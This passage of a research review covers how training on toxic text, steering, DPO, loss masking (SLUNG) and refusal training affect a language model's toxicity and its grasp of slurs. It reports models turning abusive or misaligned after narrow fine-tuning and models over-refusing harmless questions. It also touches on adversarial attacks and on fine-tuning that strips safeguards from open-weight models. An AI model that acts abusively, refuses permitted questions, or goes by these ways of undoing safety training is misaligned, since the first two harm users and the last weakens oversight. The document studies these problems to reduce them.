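| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

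Before steering or DPO, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering made it the less toxic of the two with almost no loss of general ability, and so did DPO, by a smaller margin. Prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* gave similar results, with toxicity scores after DPO of 29.7 for the C4 model and 13.0 for the model trained with 4chan text.

Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but badly damaged the model. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability it typically assigned to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%. Some of the low toxicity might therefore come from the model writing worse text. Comparing treatments that do similar damage avoids this problem. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model led to almost the same loss, but the 4chan model scored 8.2 for toxicity and the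 C4 model scored 19.8.

Beyond 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective and toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% 4chan text (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues do not establish why toxicity rose again. They advise developers to find the best share by experiment, and they don't recommend 25%.

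### How far the result carries

The OLMo experiment used a small model and little text. At the 10% setting, the model was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so toxic text would reach the same amount if it made up 0.015% of the total. Ordinary filters may leave more than enough toxic text in a collection that large if a model needs a certain amount to represent toxicity well, but they may not if it needs a certain share. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because the amount and the share rose together.

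Low-quality text may also harm larger models less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence that looser filters work better when developers have more computing power. But it covers low-quality web text in general, so it doesn't show how filtering affects a model's knowledge of slurs.

It is also unclear which features of the 4chan data helped the model. The posts mix slurs, profanity, insults and hatred without slurs, all in an informal, conversational style that is scarcer in C4. Training a model on C4 with an equal amount of friendly forum chat in place of the 4chan posts would show how much the style contributed, but Li and colleagues did not include this comparison.

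4chan is also an odd place to learn what a slur means, because its users mostly use slurs rather than explain them. A model can learn from the posts which words occur with contempt for which groups, but a dictionary or a court judgment explains much better how offensive a word is and when people object to it.

Both Longpre and Li tested only whether models could separate toxic from harmless text, which doesn't require knowing whom a slur targets or how serious it is. A better test would compare models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, asking each to define a set of slurs, rank them by severity and translate sentences containing them. It should include rare slurs, because a filter could remove most of the pages that explain a rare slur and still leave thousands that explain a common one. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that filtering weakens comprehension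 of slurs remains indirect.

### The case for filtering

Filtering reduces toxic output in models that receive no further treatment. Longpre's results show this, and *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) also reports lower maximum toxicity in models trained on filtered text. Reducing toxicity after initial training is less thorough. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but the models still continued some prompts with toxic text.

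This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs its own model can steer every answer, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering. Further training can also undo preference tuning, which seems to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text rather than remove it. Removing either safeguard from Li's 4chan model would leave the more toxic of the two models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists resistance to harmful tampering as a benefit of filtering for open-weight models.

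Li and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They attacked their models with automatically generated text designed to provoke harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the C4 model and 82% of the time against the one trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, so the 4chan text helped only with steering.

The safety report also finds that filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge, such as virology, than against narrower behaviours. A developer who deletes virology papers wants the model to be ignorant of dangerous methods, and most users will never notice. But ignorance of slurs would also make an assistant less useful to moderators, translators and people who have just received an insult.

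A developer could try to delete the abuse and keep the explanations, but the filter would then have to distinguish using offensive language from mentioning it, which word lists can't do. The developer could instead keep the toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tested a method by Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues that puts a sentence before each training text stating whether it is toxic. When they prompted the resulting model to write a non-toxic post, its ToxiGen score was 19.0, less than half that of the untreated C4 model, and its loss was 2.73. On *RealToxicityPrompts* it scored 30.1, barely better than the untreated model's 31.2. Wang and colleagues also keep the risky text, but they change the loss function instead of adding labels.

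## Training a model to read offensive words without learning to write them

When a model trains on a toxic forum post, it learns something about what the slurs in it mean but also learns to write them. Wang and colleagues try to teach the model what slurs mean without teaching it to write them. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), keeps the post in the training data but changes which of its words the model is trained to predict.

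### How the method works

A classifier first labels each token as high-risk or low-risk. The model then reads the whole text, including the high-risk tokens, so it can use them to predict what comes later. Training applies the ordinary loss to the low-risk tokens and a different loss to the high-risk ones:

L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) log pᵢ + lᵢ fᵢ]

Here lᵢ is 1 if token i is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the preceding tokens. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of f. In the masked version, fᵢ = 0, so a high-risk token adds nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, fᵢ = log(1 − pᵢ), so the loss rises as pᵢ increases.

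Suppose the slur in "He called the goalkeeper a [slur], and the referee sent him off" is a single token and the only high-risk one. The model learns to predict "goalkeeper" and "referee" as usual, but it is not trained to predict the slur. It can still look back at the slur when predicting "sent him off", so the corrections at those later positions teach it how serious the word is.

The table shows what the slur itself adds to the loss.

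| Probability the model gave the slur | Ordinary loss | Masked loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable. If the model gives a slur probability p, the ordinary loss pushes the slur's logit up with a strength of 1 − p, and the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with a strength of p. The upward push is therefore strongest when the slur is improbable, and the downward push when it is probable. At a probability of 0.02, the upward push would be 0.98 and the downward push only 0.02.

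The masked loss doesn't directly train the model to make the slur more or less likely at that position. If a model already writes slurs readily, masking them in new text won't directly train it to stop.

Developers already use masking in fine-tuning. When Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, they calculated the loss only on the assistant's answers. This lets a model read a slur in a user's message without being trained to write it. Pretraining text isn't divided between user and assistant, so SLUNG needs a classifier.

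### Toxic posts from Reddit

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They took a late checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and repeated about the last 4 billion tokens of training. They replaced some of the original documents with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. These posts contained 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total.

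The classifier scored whole sentences, and every token received its sentence's score. Only 34 million of the 212 million tokens were in sentences it rated definitely toxic.

| Reddit sentences | Tokens | Ordinary training | Masked SLUNG | Unlikelihood SLUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic (score below 0.0001) | 97 million | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Possibly toxic | 81 million | Ordinary loss | Masked | Ordinary loss |
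| Definitely toxic (score above 0.99) | 34 million | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood loss |

The researchers limited the unlikelihood loss to the definitely toxic sentences because applying it to the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. A classifier's mistakes do more damage under this loss because it penalises the model for writing harmless sentences that the classifier flags as toxic.

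To measure production, they had each model continue 2,000 *RealToxicityPrompts* openings and scored the results with Perspective. To measure comprehension, they used linear probes on toxicity-labeled comments from CivilComments. They trained each version three times.

The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text, but its probes were the worst at recognising toxicity. The model trained on all the Reddit posts with the ordinary loss wrote by far the most toxic text. Both SLUNG models beat that model on the probe test while writing much less toxic text. Another model, trained only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences, did no better than the original on the probe test, which is evidence that the toxic sentences helped, and not just Reddit's informal style.

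It is less obvious why SLUNG's probes beat those of the model that was trained to write the toxic text. One possible reason is that the probes use activations from the last layer, which in an ordinary model mostly serve to predict the next token. In a masked sentence, the activations only have to help predict later, low-risk text, and general information that somebody is being abusive may be more useful for that.

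After a round of supervised fine-tuning, all the models' probes improved, and the SLUNG models still offered the best tradeoffs between recognising toxicity and not producing it.

In a smaller experiment, with 1 billion tokens of training and one run per setting, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount increased, models trained with masked SLUNG kept getting better at recognising toxicity. Their output also became more toxic, though much less so than with the ordinary loss.

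The unlikelihood loss had the side effect of making the model worse at predicting harmless text. On unseen, harmless Reddit posts, its perplexity was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalising toxic Reddit sentences also moved the model away from harmless text in the same style. This is plausible because the penalty applied to every token in a flagged sentence, including words like "the" and "you".

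The production test could also miss some of what the models had learned, because it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a model gives a slur a probability of 10% and a harmless word 40%, greedy decoding will never produce the slur at that point, but sampling from the model's probabilities, as many assistants do, would produce it about one time in ten. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per opening, which is a better way to find rare toxic output.

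### Authors the model can describe but not name

A second experiment tested whether a model can learn facts about something whose name it avoids. Wang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and labelled only the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model the questions, counted how many answers contained an invented author's first or last name, and had GPT-4o grade the facts in the answers.

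| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model used names often because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models worded their answers to avoid them. For example, when asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model answered that "she" is best known for writing chick lit. An assistant can similarly answer a question about a slur without repeating it by saying "that word is a serious insult".

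The model learned less with masking than with the ordinary loss. It gave fully correct answers about a quarter less often, but still six times as often as the untrained model.

The masked model avoided names even though nothing penalised it for writing them. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a token can be enough to make a model avoid it. A likely explanation is that the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1. Wherever the loss still applied, the correct token was something other than a name, so training made other words more probable and names less probable. At the start of an answer, for example, training taught the model to write "She" or "The" but never "Roshni".

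### Avoiding a word or avoiding its use

Neither experiment tested whether a model can explain or translate a slur. The Reddit experiment tested only whether a probe could separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The author experiment tested answers to questions, but its training text stated the facts in plain sentences. Abusive posts seldom define the slurs they contain, so a model would have to work out the meaning from context.

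Labelling whole sentences makes it harder for the model to learn to understand offensive words. If the classifier flags the sentence about the goalkeeper, training masks "the referee sent him off" along with the slur. The model then isn't trained to predict the referee's reaction, and can learn about the slur only from low-risk tokens in later sentences. If a forum post consists of one abusive sentence, the model learns nothing from it because the whole post is masked.

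The classifier may also flag sentences that quote a slur to condemn it. "Nobody should have to hear the word [slur] at work" contains the same word that an insult would, and a classifier that can't recognise quotation could give both a high score. SLUNG would then discourage the model from writing either sentence, so the model would probably learn to avoid the slur itself rather than to avoid using it against people. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but their author experiment suggests a similar effect, because the model learned to leave out authors' names even though the training text only described the authors.

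In effect, the model would follow the string rule, which works worst when a user needs the exact word.

SLUNG works with any classifier, so a developer could use one that distinguishes use from mention and apply the ordinary loss to mentions. Training would then teach the model to write slurs in definitions and quotations, but not in insults. The model might learn to mention slurs without using them, or it might become more likely to write them everywhere. Only an experiment could show which, and it would need a classifier that recognises mentions much better than a word list does.

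### Older ways to train on bad examples

The unlikelihood loss is older than SLUNG. Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, a fault that the ordinary loss doesn't directly penalise. Later researchers used it to make chatbots contradict themselves less often.

The loss lowers a bad token's probability without favouring any particular replacement. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed a loss that does both. At each bad token, it picks an alternative at random from the tokens the model already ranks highest, with more probable ones more likely to be picked. It then compares the logit of the bad token, s⁻, with that of the alternative, s⁺:

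L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Because exp(s⁻ − s⁺) is the slur's probability divided by the alternative's, the loss depends on how probable the slur is relative to the alternative. Suppose the slur about the goalkeeper has a probability of 0.02. If the alternative is "cheat", with a probability of 0.2, the loss is log(1.1), or about 0.10. If "cheat" has a probability of 0.02 too, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The unlikelihood loss would be about 0.02 in both cases. CRINGE can therefore penalize an improbable slur heavily when the model gives no alternative a much higher probability.

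Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. People online often answer abuse with abuse, and chatbots trained on such conversations learn to do the same. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on good and bad examples, including toxic comments from Wikipedia. They then had it write new replies, labelled them with a classifier and trained it again on the larger set. On this task and two others, repeated training gave better overall results than every method they compared it with, including the unlikelihood loss.

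The researchers measured how often the chatbot replied safely to toxic messages and how closely its ordinary replies matched human ones. Neither measure shows whether it still understood the toxic messages. A chatbot could score well by changing the subject whenever it recognises an insult, but that wouldn't help someone who wants the insult explained.

### Training with labels and requests

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and add a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label to the text. Every token then contributes −log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) to the loss, where c is the label. The model still learns to write slurs, but mainly after the "toxic" label. When people use the model, the developer supplies the "non-toxic" label. Li and colleagues found that one version of this method more than halved toxicity on one set of prompts but hardly changed it on another.

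Wang and colleagues object that such a model has learned to write toxic text, so an attacker can make it do so, especially if the weights are public and the attacker can supply the "toxic" label. The objection is fair, but translators and moderators can use the same ability when they need the exact word. A toxicity label also has the same weakness as SLUNG's classifier if it marks a dictionary entry and an insult as equally toxic.

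Inoculation prompting replaces the label with a request. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They chose replies that were persuasive and toxic. Before each post, they inserted a request for a mean or harassing reply. In one version, they also asked for profanity. They left the request out when they tested the model.

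Four of the five requests Wichers and colleagues tried led to less harassment than training without a request and adding a safety instruction at test time. The fifth, for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", failed, perhaps because the model didn't know what sort of text that meant. Strong wording worked better than weak wording. They think the request prevents the model from learning to be abusive when nobody asks, because it already accounts for the rudeness of the training replies.

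The model trained this way also wrote less harassing text when the researchers asked for a mean reply. However, preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The researchers measured how persuasive and harassing the replies were, but not whether the model understood abuse better after training on it.

### Whether framing works like quotation marks

A request for a mean reply, a little like quotation marks, separates the abusive words from the voice the model should normally use. Some evidence on how well such framing works comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly in one narrow way also starts to behave badly elsewhere.

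In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give users code with security flaws they had not asked for. The models then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers attributed this to the educational request, which gives the assistant an innocent reason to write the code.

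This resembles the difference between using a slur and quoting it for a class. Later work makes the result less reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training on the educational version. The model still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when a note was added saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. In one example, the model gave a thoughtful answer about gender roles without the note, but replied that women belong in the kitchen when the note was included. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

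If training on slurs had the same effect as training on insecure code, a model trained to write slurs only in lessons might seem safe in general but become abusive when a teacher asks for help. The people with the best reason to discuss slurs would then be the most exposed to abuse. This is speculative, since the experiment used no offensive language in training, but a developer could check by testing the model with prompts that resemble the training text.

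The framing effect doesn't appear in every model either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same two sets of code. The first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers with the insecure set than with the educational one. After 375 steps, though, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

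### The toxic persona

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with the features whose activity had increased most.

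They called the most influential feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil villain, and pushing misaligned models away from it made them behave better. The researchers suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty characters because they make such answers more probable.

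Many of the passages that activated the feature most strongly were quotations. On this account, quotation marks around a villain's speech can't stop a model from learning to imitate the villain, because predicting the speech requires knowing how the villain talks. An assistant's behaviour depends on whether later training makes it speak in that voice. SLUNG could reduce the practice a model gets at writing such speech, but nobody has reported whether it also weakens the toxic persona.

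In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether human writing about such characters is enough to cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar features in open models. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. The researchers then had a language model write a matching user request for each of the top documents. They fine-tuned models to answer each request with the document's text, after removing web clutter but keeping the human author's content and tone.

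This didn't reliably work. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3's misalignment rate rose to 10.42%, and under 10% of its answers were incoherent. New requests and answers based on randomly chosen documents gave a rate of 3.96%, so the subject matter contributed too.

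The human documents also appeared as the assistant's answers, so putting text in the assistant's voice can't be the whole explanation. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the structure of the synthetic answers or their machine-written phrasing made the difference. The result is mildly encouraging for developers who keep offensive forum posts in pretraining, because it suggests that examples of an assistant behaving badly are more dangerous than raw web text about bad people. But the result comes from fine-tuning on a thousand documents, which is very different from pretraining on billions of tokens.

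According to Domingues and colleagues, some researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the training data implies, and others to the training process, rather than to a persona. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models on 13 datasets, measuring how far fine-tuning increased each kind of bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. For abusive and toxic content, the average was 0.64 in the worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.00 in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral had also become less capable, which may account for part of its score, and the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.

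Common tests for misalignment can miss discrimination. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A developer who trains a model on offensive text would therefore need to test for discrimination directly.

### Fine-tuning on swearing

The small study *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on profane answers and another on polite ones. The original Llama model wrote the polite answers in response to questions about random Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out answers that were hostile to the reader or demeaned a culture or ethnic group, which left about 2,000 examples.

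The automatic judge gave the swearing model many low scores, some of them plainly unfair. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a sweary but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. The researcher changed the judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Of the 75 lowest-scoring answers, the researcher considered only 10 clearly malicious and another 2 selfish. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones.

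Most of the answers sounded like someone who swears a lot, and the harmful ones sounded like an unpleasant person rather than a cartoon villain. In one harmful answer, the model asked the user to track down a woman and described her in crude sexual terms, even though the screening was meant to leave only harmless profanity. The persona explanation fits this well, because people who swear constantly in web text are probably more likely to talk about women that way.

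The study used one small model, and the researcher made nearly all the final judgments, with family members checking ten. Some related evidence supports the study. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) produced misalignment by fine-tuning a model on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. In the follow-up *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist compared the changes inside models trained on profanity and on other data, and found more than one distinct cluster. Learning to swear may therefore change a model differently from learning to give bad advice.

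None of these studies fine-tuned a model on slurs. A direct test of framing would train two copies of a model on the same sentences containing slurs. One copy would learn to write the sentences as its own remarks, and the other would learn to quote them and explain what the slurs mean and whom they target. Researchers could then ask both copies to define other slurs, translate threats and chat about ordinary subjects, with and without mentioning a classroom. If quoting the sentences keeps the model from adopting them as its own speech, the second copy should explain slurs well without demeaning anyone, even when the user claims to be a teacher.

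## Whether refusal training erases knowledge or blocks it

A model has usually learned what common slurs mean before refusal training starts. Suppose the finished assistant replies "I can't help with that" to the user who received "Typical [slur], late again." Refusal training may have erased what the model learned about the word, or the model may still have the information and fail to use it. The user gets the same useless reply either way, so refusal rates, which vary with the task, don't show which happened.

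### Three meanings of "eroded comprehension"

People who say that safety training has eroded a model's comprehension could mean any of three things.

| What happened to the knowledge | What the model does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| It is gone | Gets the slur's meaning or target wrong | The model knew the word before training, but new probes now fail, and its answers stay wrong when it stops refusing |
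| It is blocked | Refuses or gives a vague answer | The activations or token probabilities favour the right answer, which appears when the refusal weakens |
| It is misapplied | Defines the slur correctly but treats a question about it as abuse | Correct definitions, along with mistakes that depend on wording or context |

Loss of knowledge is the hardest of the three to prove. A linear probe can miss knowledge that the model stores in a form a weighted sum can't extract. If retraining on a handful of examples restores good definitions of many slurs that aren't among the examples, the knowledge was probably still there. Researchers also need to compare the model with its version from before refusal training, because it may never have learned a rare slur.

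### Toxic vectors that survive preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence of blocking in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO, a form of preference tuning, to make the small, old model GPT-2 medium less toxic, then examined what had changed inside it.

Each training pair consisted of an ordinary and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. The loss for one pair is:

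L = −log σ(β log(p₊/r₊) − β log(p₋/r₋))

In this formula, p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the ordinary and the toxic continuation, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the original model gave them. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the ordinary continuation becomes more probable, relative to the toxic one, than it was in the original model. The formula does not reward the model for forgetting what the toxic continuation means.

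Before this training, Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that make it write toxic words. Each of the thousands of neurons in a layer has a fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, which it adds to the model's activations when it is active. This makes some tokens more probable. The researchers trained a toxicity probe, which was 94% accurate, and picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these "toxic vectors" promoted swear words or insults.

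DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. For example, the original model completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, and the retrained one with "work". Yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Like every other set of weights, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons that add the toxic vectors became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text, and made the model toxic again by reactivating those neurons.

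Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later corrected this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took four models from before DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% (Gemma-2-2B) and 24% (GPT-2) of DPO's effect. Most of the reduction came from small changes in activity across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted the model's activations away from toxicity, and the rest shifted them towards it. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

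The correction changes the account of how DPO works, but the value vectors in all four models still had a similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. That figure is limited evidence that the models kept their knowledge, because the same tiny changes to the weights were enough to halve the toxicity and might also have affected other abilities. The survival of the toxic vectors also shows only that GPT-2 kept the means of producing offensive words, not that it could still tell a user what they meant.

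### Whether probes can still find toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, report a result that looks more like a loss of knowledge. They had Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic comments and trained it with DPO to prefer the replies that a text classifier rated least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. They then trained new probes to recognise toxic replies from the model's activations, but these reached an AUROC of only 0.770, where guessing gives 0.5.

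The drop depended on how Wehner and Fritz chose the preferred replies. When they used one probe instead of the text classifier, new probes reached 0.926 after training. When they used ten, new probes reached 0.992. These versions still wrote toxic replies 14 to 15% of the time, so a model can become less toxic without its toxicity becoming much harder to detect.

The researchers ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. Their probes also used activations recorded while the model was writing its own reply, so a low score doesn't show that the model became worse at understanding the comments it read. The toxic replies that remained after training may also have been milder, and so harder for any probe to detect.

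In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues probed more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models for information about the toxicity of the text they read. Some models were only pretrained, and others were also trained to follow instructions. The less toxic models encoded more information about the toxicity of their input. If suppressing toxic output usually destroyed recognition, they should have encoded less. A better-trained model may both recognise abuse more reliably and write less of it, which could explain part of this pattern, but the researchers also report causal evidence for the link.

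They found the information mainly in the lower layers, which process the text first, whereas Lee and colleagues had located toxicity in the upper layers. A model could therefore recognise a slur in its lower layers, while training mostly changes how later layers use that recognition to choose the next word.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that whether a model refuses a request does not always match whether it has judged the request harmful. Chat software adds a few special tokens between the user's request and the start of the answer. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these added tokens.

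At each point, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the request, the activations for wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the average for accepted harmless requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer, they were closer to the average for refused harmful requests. So the model refused these requests even though its activations had marked them as harmless.

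The difference between two such averages gives a direction in the space of activations. Shifting the activations towards either harmfulness or refusal made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, a shift towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a shift towards refusal mostly left it at "No".

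This test is weaker than it appears. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model that was refusing would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only trigger words typical of refusals. But "No" is both such a word and the correct answer for a harmless request, so pushing the model towards refusal could produce "No" however it judged the request. The comparison of activations doesn't have this problem, and the two shifts did have opposite effects on the answers.

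*HARC* (2026) supports the separation with similar results across five model families, though the angle between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions differ most in the late layers.

The separation suggests a simpler way to fix refusals of harmless requests that contain harmful words. Training may have taught a model to refuse "What does [slur] mean, and how serious is it?" only because the question contains a slur. If the model still represents the question as harmless, the developer can train it to answer such questions without reteaching it what the slur means. Zhao and colleagues also used this internal representation to detect false refusals.

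However, they studied harmless requests in general and found that the harmfulness direction can differ between risk categories. A model that separates harmful from harmless questions about weapons might not do so for questions about slurs.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports evidence that a model can misjudge whether a prompt is harmful. A classifier trained on a model's activations could separate ordinary harmless prompts from malicious ones, but it became unreliable on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, whose activations overlapped with those for malicious prompts. On this account, the model misapplies its knowledge by partly mistaking the user's question for abuse, rather than judging the question correctly and refusing anyway.

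The two findings may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues also saw wrongly refused requests move towards the refused group just before the answer, so a classifier using activations from that point would find the same overlap. Models may also differ, and a prompt with an obviously innocent purpose may be easier to judge than one that only gives a slur.

### Knowledge that a refusal can hide

A refusal can also hide factual knowledge. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from two large opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. The questions were about cultural values, not slurs, and the 29 they classed as sensitive covered topics such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people.

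They scored an answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − people's average| / (highest option − lowest option)

On a scale from 1 to 4, if people averaged 3.1 and the model answered 2, the score would be 1 − 1.1/3, or 0.63. When a model refused, the researchers took the probabilities it had given to the possible answers at the first token of its reply and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gave "3" a probability of 0.03, "4" a probability of 0.01, and almost everything else to the opening words of a refusal. After rescaling, "3" has 0.75 and "4" has 0.25, so the model's hidden answer is their weighted average, 3.25, which scores 0.95.

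On the sensitive questions, the models' hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, and the answers they gave openly scored 0.690. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through safety or preference training. Zahraei and colleagues also varied the strength of one model's tendency to refuse while it was writing. When they removed that tendency, the model gave the answer that its hidden probabilities had favoured.

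They could track the change during OLMo-32B's training because its developers released versions from several stages. The table shows the model's results on the sensitive questions.

| Training completed | Refusals | Score of the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, but the answers the model still gave were no less accurate. We would expect this if refusal training blocked knowledge rather than erased it, but the accuracy score excludes the questions the model refused. If the model stopped answering the questions it found hardest, its average accuracy could hold steady even as its knowledge got worse.

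A similar problem affects the comparison between 0.718 and 0.690, because the models refused some topics more than others. They refused questions about LGBTQ people most often but were fairly accurate when they answered them. They readily answered questions about gender equality and often got them wrong. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which questions the models refused. The gap in average scores also disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive set to 222 questions. The researchers take this to mean the effect is limited to topics that safety training targets directly.

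The models also had real gaps. Of the 29 sensitive questions, Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 as suppression and 9 as misrepresentation, in which the models answered freely but differed from the survey. The models handled the other 9 well. Most of the misrepresentation cases were about gender equality. Changing the models' refusals would not correct misrepresentation, because refusals weren't blocking better answers.

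Models refused less and answered more accurately when asked how an average person from a country would answer than when asked to answer as that person. In the first version, the model reports somebody else's view, much as it would if a user asked what a colleague meant by a slur. Models that hadn't learned to refuse gained almost nothing from the change. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers of all, with very few extra refusals on sensitive topics, so safety training doesn't have to increase refusals or reduce accuracy this way.

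The same method could work for slurs. When a model refuses to say which group a word targets, a researcher could compare the probabilities it gives to the names of several groups. Severity would be harder to test, because there is no large survey in which people rate how offensive each rare slur is.

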